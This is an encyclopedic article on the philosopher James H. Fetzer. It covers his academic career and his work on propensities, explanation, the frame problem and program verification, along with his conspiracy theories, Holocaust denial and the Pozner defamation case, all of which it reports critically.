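# James H. Fetzer: philosopher of science and critic of the computational theory of mind

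## Fetzer's career, books and public record

James Henry Fetzer (born 6 December 1940 in Pasadena, California) is an American philosopher of science who taught at the University of Minnesota Duluth from 1987 until he retired in 2006. He first worked on probability, scientific laws and explanation, and turned to computers and minds in the 1980s. Computer scientists remember him mainly for a 1988 article attacking the claims some of them made for mathematical proofs about programs, and philosophers of cognitive science for his argument that human minds are not computers. Most people outside philosophy who know his name know it because he denies the Holocaust and has, since the early 1990s, promoted conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Sandy Hook school shooting and many other events. In 2019 a Wisconsin jury decided he should pay $450,000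 to the father of a child who died at Sandy Hook.

Fetzer opposed computationalism, the view that thinking is computation. In the version he attacked, the mind is related to the brain as a program is to a computer. A mind would then be something like software that runs on neurons in humans but could in principle run on other hardware. Other critics came before him. Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and a feel for situations that no set of explicit rules captures. John Searle had argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the form of symbols. Fetzer published his first long paper on the subject, "Signs and Minds", in 1988. He added a rival theory, on which minds are users of signs.

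### From Princeton to Duluth

Fetzer studied philosophy at Princeton and wrote his undergraduate thesis under Carl Hempel. Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and prior conditions, an account that shaped debate about explanation for a generation. The thesis won the Dickinson Prize, and Fetzer graduated magna cum laude in 1962. He then spent four years as a Marine Corps officer, serving in an artillery unit and partly on Okinawa. He resigned as a captain in 1966 to enter graduate school at Indiana University, where he earned a master's degree in 1968 and, after a year at Columbia, a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science in 1970.

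The University of Kentucky hired him that year as an assistant professor. He won its Distinguished Teaching Award for 1973–74, but the university denied him tenure in 1977, and he did not hold another permanent post for ten years. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Curriculum Vitae* for Fetzer, evidently his own compilation, lists temporary positions at Virginia, Cincinnati (two years, the second on a National Science Foundation fellowship), North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and then New College at the University of South Florida for most of 1981 to 1986, with a semester back at Virginia. He published his first book in 1981 and guest-edited five issues of *Synthese*, one of the main journals in the philosophy of science, between 1979 and 1983.

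His last post before Duluth was a postdoctoral fellowship in computer science at Wright State University in Ohio, which he held in 1986–87, in his mid-forties. It gave him the material for much of what he wrote over the next decade. He became a full professor at Duluth in 1987, chaired the philosophy department from 1988 to 1992, and ran the Master of Liberal Studies programme from 1996 until he retired.

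Fetzer received honours fairly steadily during his years at Duluth. The University of Helsinki gave him its medal in 1990, he was president of the Minnesota Philosophical Society in 1991–92, and his college twice gave him its research award. The most substantial honour came in 1996, when the University of Minnesota made him a Distinguished McKnight University Professor. The university gives this title to mid-career professors for their research, and they keep it until they leave or retire. It is stronger evidence of his standing than most of his other honours because professors compete for it across the whole university. By 1996 he had already been promoting theories about the Kennedy assassination for several years.

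### Books and journals

Fetzer has published more than a hundred articles and about twenty books in philosophy, including those he edited. He wrote seven of the books alone.

| Year | Book | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | *Scientific Knowledge* | Causation, explanation and the testing of hypotheses, with his theory of probability at the centre |
| 1990 | *Artificial Intelligence: Its Scope and Limits* | The philosophical foundations of AI, and the case for minds as users of signs |
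| 1991 (2nd edition 1996) | *Philosophy and Cognitive Science* | A short textbook on theories of mind |
| 1993 | *Philosophy of Science* | A companion textbook on laws, explanation and probability |
| 2001 | *Computers and Cognition: Why Minds Are Not Machines* | His main papers on minds, computers and program verification, most of them from 1988 to 1998 |
| 2005 | *The Evolution of Intelligence* | Whether humans are the only animals with minds |
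| 2007 | *Render Unto Darwin* | A defence of science, and of evolution in particular, against the American Christian right |

Fetzer's edited volumes follow the same interests. *Probability and Causality* (1988) honours Wesley Salmon, a leading theorist of explanation. *Program Verification* (1993), edited with Timothy Colburn and Terry Rankin, gathers papers from the debate that Fetzer's 1988 article had intensified. *The New Theory of Reference* (1998), edited with Paul Humphreys, covers the dispute over whether Saul Kripke or Ruth Barcan Marcus first had certain ideas about how names work. Fetzer also edited two Oxford volumes on Hempel, in 2000 and 2001. *The Place of Probability in Science*, edited with Ellery Eells, came out in 2010, well after he had become notorious.

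Reviewers liked Fetzer's books on minds and AI. Jan Woleński, a Polish logician, wrote in 1992 that the 1990 book gave a general panorama of AI's foundational problems, at levels from very elementary to quite advanced. Justin Leiber thought the second edition of the cognitive science textbook was possibly the best short introduction there was. His review appeared in 1999 in *Minds and Machines*, which Fetzer edited, and that is a reason for some caution about his praise. To a small degree, the same caution applies to the 1990 and 2001 books, both published in a series Fetzer edited. His articles in *Philosophy of Science*, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, are better evidence of what other people were willing to publish, because other editors made the decisions.

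Fetzer probably contributed as much to the philosophy of computing by editing as by writing. In 1991 he founded *Minds and Machines*, a journal for philosophy, AI and cognitive science, which he edited for ten years and then co-edited until 2002. He also founded the book series Studies in Cognitive Systems in 1986 and edited it for twenty years; it had reached at least twenty-five volumes by 2001. He also helped found the Society for Machines and Mentality. Philosophers who wanted to write about computers in 1985 had few obvious places to publish, and Fetzer created two more with his journal and series.

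Fetzer was also a co-editor of *Synthese* from 1990 to 1999, and his last dispute within academic philosophy involved that journal. He and Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, guest-edited "Evolution and Its Rivals", an issue on creationism and intelligent design. Fetzer accepted evolution, as the overwhelming majority of biologists do. One article, by the philosopher Barbara Forrest, sharply criticised Francis Beckwith, who had written on whether American public schools may lawfully teach intelligent design. The issue appeared in print in 2011 with a note from the journal's editors-in-chief, who regretted that parts of it fell below the usual standards of politeness. Branch and Fetzer protested publicly. Some philosophers, including Brian Leiter, called for a boycott of the journal because they believed its editors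 had given in to pressure from Beckwith's supporters.

His CV lists *Assassination Research*, which he founded in 2002, alongside his posts on the editorial boards of philosophy journals.

### Conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial

Fetzer took up the Kennedy assassination in the early 1990s, and his book *Assassination Science* appeared in 1998. He blamed the government for Kennedy's death, and later blamed a Republican plot for the plane crash that killed Senator Paul Wellstone of Minnesota in 2002. In 2005 he and the physicist Steven Jones founded Scholars for 9/11 Truth, a group that held the American government responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001. About a year later, Jones and others broke away because Fetzer backed a theory about energy weapons that they thought exposed them to ridicule. These claims are false, as are his later claims that many subsequent attacks and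 shootings were hoaxes or training exercises.

He also denies the Holocaust, which is among the best documented events of the twentieth century. Conspiracy Watch, an organisation that monitors conspiracy theories, dates his promotion of Holocaust denial to the 1990s in its profile *James Fetzer*, but gives no example from that decade. The clearest documented case is from 2014, when he wrote the foreword to a book of Holocaust denial by Nicholas Kollerstrom. He has since himself called the history of the Holocaust provably false. The denial fits with many of his other claims, since he has accused Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, of a part in the Kennedy assassination, the 9/11 attacks and the Sandy Hook shooting. Jovan Byford, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, described the 9/11 accusation as a modern form of an old antisemitic slander about Jewish disloyalty. Fetzer's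 outlets have included the Iranian state-owned Press TV and the website *Veterans Today*.

Fetzer had retired before most of this, but he kept the title of professor emeritus, and people often introduced him by it. In 2013, officials at the University of Minnesota Duluth said that he had a right to his views and a duty to make clear that he was not speaking for the university. His university web pages, including *Curriculum Vitae for Cognitive Science*, now open with a firmer notice, in which the university calls him a conspiracy theorist and says that it does not endorse his theories. It adds that its academic freedom policy covers emeritus professors and protects them from institutional discipline for what they say on public matters.

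### The Pozner case

Fetzer's claims about Sandy Hook were the ones that reached a court. In *Leonard Pozner v. James Fetzer*, Fitzpatrick (2021), writing for the Wisconsin Court of Appeals, gave the background as facts not reasonably in dispute. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children aged six and seven and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Leonard Pozner's six-year-old son Noah was among them. When conspiracy theorists began to say that Noah had never existed, Pozner posted a copy of the death certificate online to show that his son had lived and died. Fetzer was an editor of *Nobody Died at Sandy Hook*, first published in 2015, and three passages in its second edition (2016) called the certificate a fake or a forgery. He repeated the accusation on a blog in August 2018.

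Pozner sued in November 2018 in Dane County, Wisconsin, the state where Fetzer lives. He also sued the publisher and Fetzer's co-editor, Mike Palecek, both of whom settled. In Wisconsin, a private person suing for defamation must show that the defendant made a false statement about him, that it was communicated in writing to someone else, and that it tends to damage his reputation. Fetzer did not deny publishing the four statements and disputed only whether they were false. On 18 June 2019 the trial judge, Frank Remington, found no genuine dispute of fact on that point for a jury to settle. He granted partial summary judgment, ruling that the statements were defamatory. On 15 October a jury awarded Pozner $450,000 in damages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). In December Remington permanently barred Fetzer from repeating the statements.

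On appeal, Fetzer mainly complained that Remington had stopped him from arguing that the shooting never happened. If that were true, the death certificate would also have been false, and truth is a complete defence to defamation. The appeal judges reviewed the transcript and found that Remington had not prevented him from making this argument. He had limited what Fetzer could demand from Pozner before trial. He refused a request for the boy's original kindergarten report card, for example, but ordered Pozner to produce the birth certificate and information about funeral expenses, because a lack of funeral costs might have fitted Fetzer's theory. Fetzer remained free to offer any other evidence he had.

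Some of the evidence on damages concerned what third parties had said to Pozner after reading Fetzer. Fetzer also argued that the First Amendment barred the jury from awarding damages for other people's words unless he had incited those people in the strict legal sense. The court did not decide the point because Fetzer had forfeited the argument by neither objecting to the evidence at trial nor asking for a jury instruction about it. Fitzpatrick added that most of Pozner's claim concerned direct harm, citing expert testimony that Fetzer's statements themselves had kept Pozner from recovering from post-traumatic stress disorder.

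Fetzer owed the larger sum for contempt of court. Pozner had given a videotaped deposition under a protective order that restricted who could see it, and Fetzer shared it with someone the order did not allow to see it. Remington found him in contempt and let the jury hear about it. About two weeks after that finding, Fetzer gave the same person the deposition again, and a link to it appeared on a blog. Citing his health, he had asked not to be jailed, which left a payment as the remedy. The two sides agreed on a figure for Pozner's legal fees, though Fetzer kept the right to appeal the decision to award them. Remington (2020), in *Amended Order*, directed him to pay $650,000. The Court of Appeals upheld the defamation ruling, the verdict and the contempt award on 18 March 2021, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 3 October 2022.

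Since then the litigation has been about collecting the money or about Fetzer's attempts to start again. In 2022 Remington transferred to Pozner whatever rights Fetzer had in four editions of the book and the contents of four websites, and credited Fetzer with $100,000 against his debt. The figure was four times the $25,000 in royalties from one edition, and Remington thought it well above what the property would fetch. Fetzer objected that Pozner wanted the books only to suppress them. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals let the transfer stand in *Leonard Pozner v. James Fetzer* (2023).

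Fetzer won one appeal. In 2023 Remington ordered $2,004.46 taken from Fetzer's bank accounts without giving him a proper chance to reply, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeals sent the matter back. Fetzer then submitted an old brief and no evidence. Remington (2024), in *Decision and Order Granting Leonard Pozner's Motion for Disbursement of Funds*, ordered the money disbursed again and noted that Fetzer had still not paid the judgment. He put the debt as of May 2023 at $357,395.13. That is close to the jury's award minus the $100,000 credit, so it seems to leave out the $650,000.

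In June 2024 Fetzer tried to reopen the whole judgment. He alleged a fraud involving the federal emergency agency, the media, the Obama administration, Pozner's lawyers and Remington himself, and filed more than five hundred pages of documents in support. They included two copies of the dead boy's passport with the number visible, which Remington had ordered him in 2019 not to file. Remington refused to reopen the case. A fine seemed pointless because Fetzer was not paying what he already owed, so Remington (2024), in *Decision and Order Sanctioning James Fetzer Under Wis. Stat. § 802.05*, restricted his access to the courts instead. Since 4 October 2024 Fetzer has needed a judge's written approval or a lawyer's signature to file anything about the Pozners or Sandy Hook in a Wisconsin circuit court. He can still appeal.

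Fetzer appealed, and the Wisconsin Court of Appeals ruled against him twice on 16 April 2026. One order, *Leonard Pozner v. James Fetzer* (2026), confirmed the payment of the $2,004.46. In the other, also titled *Leonard Pozner v. James Fetzer* (2026), the same three judges upheld the refusal to reopen the judgment. They found that Fetzer was trying to reargue what the courts had already decided, and warned that they might act to curb this if he did it again.

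## From single-case probability to artificial intelligence

Fetzer's early work was on what it means to give a probability to a single event. Suppose someone makes an ordinary six-sided die, throws it once and melts it down. Most people would say that the die had a one-in-six chance of landing on six. That is hard to make sense of if a probability is a frequency, the proportion of trials with a given outcome. This die was thrown only once, so the proportion of sixes is either 1 or 0, however well made the die was.

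Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, the best-known defenders of the frequency view, therefore defined an outcome's probability as the value its proportion approaches as a series of trials goes on for ever. No real die is thrown for ever, so one has to count the throws of other dice or imagine throws that never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a problem with each. Someone's chance of living to eighty changes depending on whether we count him among men, among non-smokers or among philosophy professors, and frequencies alone don't tell us which group to use. In an imagined endless series, the proportions depend on the order of the items. Even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in the usual order, but only a quarter if we list three odd numbers before each even one. Von Mises accepted that a single case has no probability,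 and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person.

### Tendencies instead of frequencies

Karl Popper proposed an alternative in 1957. He took probabilities to be propensities, which are dispositions of a physical set-up, as fragility is a disposition of glass. At first he meant dispositions to produce certain frequencies over a long run. In *Dispositional Probabilities* (1971), Fetzer distinguished this long-run view from a single-case view, which he defended for the rest of his career. On Popper's early view, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land on six in about a sixth of a long series of throws. Fetzer held that it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on six on a single throw. The melted die had that tendency when it left the thrower's hand, even though nobody will throw it again.

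Fetzer's favourite scientific example was radioactive decay. Polonium-218 has a half-life of 3.05 minutes, so about half of any large sample decays in that time. In his account, this happens because each atom has a tendency of strength 1/2 to decay within 3.05 minutes. Each atom can decay only once, so physics has many cases like that of the melted die.

Single-case propensities still have to connect with frequencies, because only frequencies can be counted. If every throw of a die has the same propensities and no throw affects another, probability theory supplies the connection. In 600 throws of a fair die, for example, there is roughly a 95% chance of between 82 and 118 sixes. Eells and Fetzer (2010), in *The Place of Probability in Science*, describe propensities as predicting and explaining frequencies, and frequencies as evidence for propensities. Fetzer's rule was to wait until the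 frequencies had settled and stayed stable despite attempts to change them, and then to accept the hypothesis that made them most probable.

Some critics find single-case propensities empty. Donald Gillies, who defends a long-run propensity theory, objects that statements about them are untestable. Elliott Sober compares propensities to the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's joke about a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Fetzer didn't mind the comparison much. He thought that the sentence about opium, properly understood, states something like a law, because it ascribes to opium a property that opium can't lose while remaining opium. By contrast, "Every Volkswagen is grey" could be true for a while without being a law, because a Volkswagen can lose its colour and still be a Volkswagen.

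Gillies's objection is harder to answer. We can test a claim about the melted die only by throwing other dice that we take to be similar in every way that matters. So the old problem of deciding which group to count returns as the problem of deciding which similarities matter. Fetzer still made some progress, because on his view there is a fact about which features affect the tendency, even if we don't know it.

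### Repairing Hempel's account of explanation

Fetzer used single-case propensities to fix a problem in Hempel's account of explanation as derivation from laws. Many laws are only probabilistic. For explanations that use such laws, *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) requires the laws and conditions to make the event highly probable. One could then perhaps explain why a die did not land on six, since that had a probability of 5/6, but could never explain why it landed on six.

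Wesley Salmon found a second fault in Hempel's account, which affects even explanations that use laws without exceptions. In his example, every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones took them all year, so John Jones did not become pregnant. The argument meets all of Hempel's conditions but does not explain why Jones avoided pregnancy, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite statistically relevant factors, meaning those that change the frequency of the outcome.

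Fetzer argued against Salmon's proposal in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (1977). One of his complaints was that it confuses what helps us predict an event with what explains it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, for instance, but doesn't explain the storm. He also thought that the proposal, taken strictly, defeats itself. Any throw of a die has some description that fits it alone, such as the exact time and place. The class of throws that fit this description has one member, so the frequency of sixes in it is 1 or 0. If an explanation must take account of everything that changes the frequency, it must take account of this description too, and every probability will be 1 or 0.

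Fetzer presented his own solution in "A Single Case Propensity Theory of Explanation" (1974) and, at full length, in *Scientific Knowledge* (1981). He replaced statistical relevance with causal relevance. A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if the tendency towards that outcome is stronger or weaker with the factor than without it. The exact time of a throw identifies that throw uniquely, but it normally does not affect the die's tendency to land on six, so we can leave it out.

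Fetzer then imposed one requirement on laws and another on explanations. A probabilistic law is true only if it mentions every factor that affects the strength of the tendency. But an explanation may use a law only if everything the law mentions made a difference to the event. This second requirement, which he called strict maximal specificity, rules out the pills as an explanation in John Jones's case, because they made no difference to him. Fetzer kept Hempel's demands that the event follow from the premises, that the premises include a law, and that all of them be true, but he let the event follow with any probability, however low. We can therefore explain the six by saying that a die of this kind, thrown in this way, has a propensity of 1/6 to land on six, and that someone threw it in this way.

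This improves on Hempel's version, but the same premises would have explained a two equally well if the die had landed on two. It will not satisfy anyone who wants an explanation to show why one thing happened rather than another. Fetzer held that an explanation should identify what was responsible for the event, whether or not that made the event likely.

### Humphreys' paradox

The philosopher Paul Humphreys published the best-known objection to propensities in 1985. It is easiest to see with an example. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's cans, and 1% of those are defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 2% of those are defective. An inspector picks up a defective can and asks how likely it is that machine A made it.

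Out of 1,000 cans, A makes 600, of which 6 are defective, and B makes 400, of which 8 are defective. So 6 of the 14 defective cans come from A, or about 43%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer:

P(A | defective) = (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4) = 0.006 / 0.014 ≈ 0.43

The 1% makes sense as a propensity, since machine A has a weak tendency to produce defective cans. The 43% does not, because the can has no tendency to have been made by A. One of the machines has already made it, and nothing about the can now could influence which. Causes work forwards in time, but the standard rules of probability let us reverse any conditional probability (so long as we don't divide by zero). It seems to follow that propensities are not probabilities.

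Humphreys turned this into a formal contradiction with an example from physics. In it, a photon has a propensity of 1/2 to reach a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. A photon can't pass through a mirror it never reached, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But Humphreys assumed that later events don't affect the propensities of earlier ones, and on that assumption the value is still 1/2.

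### A different calculus

Fetzer replied that propensities follow their own rules. He and the logician Donald Nute had worked these out in *Syntax, Semantics, and Ontology* (1979), six years before Humphreys published the paradox. Their paper appeared in an issue of *Synthese* that Fetzer guest-edited.

The basic unit of their calculus is a causal conditional, which states that if one thing were to happen, it would bring about another with a certain numerical strength. An example is "If machine A made this can, it would be defective, with strength 0.01." The calculus doesn't allow us to reverse such a conditional, so the paradox doesn't arise. The 43% is still a good guide to what the inspector should believe about the can, but it doesn't measure a causal tendency.

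Fetzer and Nute also had to explain what the numerical strength of a propensity means. They imagined infinitely many infinite series of trials. If a die has a propensity of 1/6 to land on six, sixes make up a sixth of the throws in the overwhelming majority of these series, though not in every one. Ellery Eells objected that "the overwhelming majority" of an infinite collection depends on how one orders it, the same problem that the even numbers raised for frequencies. Fetzer answered that nobody has access to such series, that we fix the meaning of a propensity claim by stipulation, and that the series only illustrate what to expect. This answer concedes a good deal, because we then have to take the strength of a propensity as basic.

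Philosophers still disagree about whether propensities need a calculus of their own. Humphreys thinks they do, or at least that standard probability theory can't capture them. His later paper *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* goes through the main attempts to escape the paradox and argues that a version of it remains for each. He placed Fetzer among those who take a conditional propensity to measure causal influence. On that reading, the propensity of an earlier event given a later one is zero, which still conflicts with Bayes' theorem. So Fetzer can keep his view of propensities only by giving up the standard rules of probability, as he did.

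Others think the standard rules can stay. McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, assigned all the propensities to the whole set-up at the start. Before the next can is made, the factory would have a propensity of 0.014 to produce a defective can and 0.006 to produce a defective can from machine A. The 43% is the second number divided by the first, and no influence runs backwards. Humphreys replied that this saves the mathematics but loses what was distinctive about conditional propensities, since the 43% no longer measures the strength of a disposition. Wolfgang Schwarz blames the paradox on confusing two uses of the same notation, one for a ratio of probabilities and the other for the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that Gillies also denies that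 the paradox requires a non-standard calculus.

Fetzer's reply is consistent, and he was right that causal tendencies can't be reversed the way Bayes' theorem reverses probabilities. It is less clear that he needed a new calculus. If Schwarz is right, we can use ordinary probabilities for the possible outcomes of a given set-up without reading every ratio between them as a tendency.

### From dispositions to minds

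The list of Fetzer's publications hosted by the University of Minnesota Duluth includes no article on computers before 1988, the year after he left Wright State. In 1988 he published his article on program verification and edited *Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains "Signs and Minds" and is the first volume in his book series.

The link with his earlier work is clearest in "Language and Mentality" (1989). The paper compares three approaches to language and thought: a computational one based on the form of symbols, a representational one based on what symbols stand for, and a dispositional one based on habits. Fetzer objected that the computational approach needs an implausible account of how form could give rise to content. The representational approach does better, but it can explain a symbol's meaning only through other symbols, and it eventually reaches symbols that have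 no definition. He thought only the dispositional approach could explain what these mean. For example, someone who understands a red traffic light has a habit of stopping at it, and the habit doesn't depend on a further definition.

A familiar difficulty with treating mental states as dispositions to behave is that no belief goes with any particular behaviour. A driver who knows what a red light means may drive through it because she is taking someone to hospital. Fetzer already had an answer from his work on laws. A law about a tendency has to include everything that affects it, so a law about the driver would have to include her motives and her other beliefs as well as the light. This makes the dispositional view defensible in principle, but it also means that nobody is likely ever to write down such a law in full.

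### The frame problem

Fetzer brought the two halves of his work together in "The Frame Problem: Artificial Intelligence Meets David Hume" (1990). *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* traces the technical problem to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to program a machine to reason in logic about the results of its actions. Suppose a robot paints a block red. We can write a sentence which implies that the block is now red, but it doesn't follow logically that the block is still where it was, that the door is still shut, or that the other blocks have kept their colours. We seem to need a separate sentence for each of these. With 100 kinds of action and 500 properties that might change, there could be close to 50,000 such sentences, nearly all stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

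Philosophers took up the problem and broadened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the broader question as how we can make decisions based on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't.

Fetzer thought that the frame problem was a form of the problem of induction. David Hume had asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, given that no amount of past experience logically guarantees it. A robot that concludes that the block will stay put is making a prediction of this kind. The robot can't assume that everything stays the same unless an action changes it, because milk goes sour and candles burn down by themselves. To know what will last, it needs to know the laws that govern milk, candles and blocks. On Fetzer's account, knowing a law means knowing every factor relevant to an outcome, so whatever the law leaves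 out makes no difference. If painting isn't among the factors that affect where a block is, the robot may conclude that painting won't move it.

Hayes, who had helped to discover the problem, rejected this diagnosis. He had already complained in "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't" (1987) that philosophers were using the name for problems of their own. For Hayes the frame problem is about representation. Even if a robot had a complete and true account of how its world works, and so had nothing left to learn by induction, we would still have to find a way of writing that account down without tens of thousands of sentences about what doesn't change. Hume's problem, by contrast, is about how we could be justified in believing the account.

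Fetzer published a response to Hayes the same year, and a book that Hayes co-edited reprinted both of Fetzer's papers. Fetzer's theory of laws gives him a reasonable case. Any short rule that replaces the 50,000 sentences is a general claim about what stays the same in the world. If the claim is false, the robot will make bad predictions however neatly the rule is written, and we can learn only from experience whether it is false.

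This is true, but it doesn't show that the two problems are the same, and Hayes was right about the original technical problem. Logicians, among them Raymond Reiter in 1991 and Murray Shanahan in 1997, later found workable solutions without having to answer Hume. They found compact ways to state that nothing changes except through known causes. But their methods rely on someone to supply the list of causes. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to find out for itself what affects what, and that part of the problem is much closer to the one Fetzer had in mind.

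## The 1988 dispute over program verification

Two years before he and Hayes argued about robots, Fetzer started a much louder argument with computer scientists about how far anyone can know in advance what a machine will do. It concerned program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for such proofs. They let one reason from a condition that holds before a step in the program to a condition that holds after it. If x is at least 0, for example, and the program adds 1 to x, then x is at least 1 afterwards. Chaining such steps together can prove that a program gives the right result for every possible input. Testing can rarely do this, because there are usually far too many inputs to try.

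### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, was the first well-known attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining the proof to colleagues, having referees read it, and seeing other people simplify, generalise and use it, rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. This process exposes mistakes, though it can take time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

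A proof about a program gets no such treatment, because it is long and dull and concerns a single program that somebody will soon change. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. They thought nobody would read it, and predicted that the verifier would never report success for real programs.

They also objected that someone has to turn people's informal wishes into a formal specification, and that no formal proof can cover this step, which can be large. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

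### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues were wrong about proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. In his view, mathematicians mostly publish sketches of proofs, and the social process helps them decide which sketches they could expand into real proofs. Better tools might make up for a shortage of readers, but Fetzer claimed to have found another obstacle to verification that no tool could remove.

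He set it out in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in September 1988. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof can establish how a procedure behaves on an abstract machine, because we fix by definition what an abstract machine does.
2. The word "program" is ambiguous. It can mean a procedure considered as a logical structure, or it can mean something loaded into a physical computer that causes the computer to act.
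3. We can learn what causes what in a physical system only from experience, and experience never makes us certain.
4. So a proof can tell us what a real computer will do only if we add premises about its chips and its other software, and we need evidence for those premises.

Fetzer concluded that no proof alone can guarantee what a computer will do. He wrote that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, was "not even a theoretical possibility". He called proofs about abstract machines "absolute" verification, and called reasoning about real machines "relative" because it depends on evidence.

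### The Pentium example

A fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994, illustrates the argument, and Fetzer later used it himself. Suppose a program divides x by y, multiplies the result by y, and subtracts the answer from x. In exact arithmetic this always leaves 0. Real chips round their results, so the specification might allow anything smaller than a millionth. To prove that the program meets the specification, we need the premise that the chip divides and multiplies accurately to about sixteen digits. With that premise, we can show that the program leaves far less than a millionth for numbers of a few million, which completes the proof.

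Someone then runs the program on a flawed Pentium, with x = 4,195,835 and y = 3,145,727:

| | Correct value | Flawed Pentium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x / y | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |
| x − (x / y) × y | 0 | 256 |

Intel had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. The proof correctly established that *if* the chip divides accurately, the amount left over is tiny, but this chip did not divide accurately. Logicians call such an argument valid but unsound, because its conclusion follows from its premises but one premise is false.

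The example also counts a little against Fetzer. The missing entries were a fault in the chip's design, and a proof about the design could have exposed them. In 1995 the verification researchers J Moore and Matt Kaufmann helped Intel's competitor AMD prove that the division routine in one of its chips was correct. Such a proof replaces one assumption with a more basic one, for example that each transistor works as the designers expect. Verification can therefore reduce what we have to take on evidence, often by a great deal, but can't eliminate it.

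### The letter of the ten

*Communications* received many letters about the article and printed some in March 1989. The angriest was *Editorial Process Verification*, by ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989). They said that Fetzer had attacked a parody, that nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that he had cited almost none of the field's literature. They also accused him of plain errors, such as writing that programs in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, don't lend themselves to verification. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of failing in their duty to the public.

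Peter Denning, the editor-in-chief, answered that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times. Fetzer called his critics "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false. He denied concluding that verification was useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

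Whether this was a parody depends on what people in the field had claimed. Fetzer relied mainly on Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. But Fetzer's quotation left out Hoare's qualifying words "in any given environment". The Stanford logician Jon Barwise copied the shortened version from Fetzer when writing about the dispute. He later had to print a correction from Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). Fetzer told Barwise that earlier versions of his article had marked the omission. Dudley also complained that Fetzer had quoted Hoare's 1986 statement that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, but had left out Hoare's next remark, that all the actual evidence was against these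 principles.

Other evidence supports Fetzer. McCarthy (1985) wrote that programmers should stop debugging programs and debug computer-checked proofs instead. Charlie Martin of Duke University, one of Fetzer's most persistent critics, granted that Hoare had said in print that a program no longer needs testing once someone has proved it correct. Martin called that view folly. He was writing on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, in a thread Fetzer had started, titled *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990).

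In the same thread, Martin quoted two books that had stated the limits of verification before Fetzer did. One, from 1982, explained that proofs concern an abstract machine and that whether they hold in practice depends on the hardware. In the other, from 1985, Donald Good, one of the ten, listed several ways a proved program could still go wrong and wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

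Fetzer refuted a claim that a few leading figures had made, but he wrote as if it were the aim of the whole field, even though specialists had already published the correction. Some readers took away more than he had argued. In January 1990, for example, an anonymous Usenet reply to Dave Decot (1990) cited the article for the view that probably nobody could ever write a program that proves other programs correct.

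### Verification as applied mathematics

Barwise's analysis was the most useful contribution to the dispute. He pointed out that applying mathematics always means proving things about a model, and that the results hold for the real thing only as far as the model fits it. This is true of bridges and planets as well as computers, and engineers still rely on calculations to build bridges. Models of computers fit better than most, because people design computers and know in detail how they work. He therefore agreed with Fetzer that there is a gap between proof and machine, but not that the gap makes verification not worth pursuing.

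Barwise called the mistake of confusing a model with the thing modelled the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought Fetzer had avoided it about computers more successfully than his opponents, but had committed it about proofs. Fetzer took a real proof to be a sequence of formulas in which each follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but Barwise considered this only the logician's model of a proof. For example, mathematicians often prove one case and add that the others follow by symmetry. This is good reasoning, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for it.

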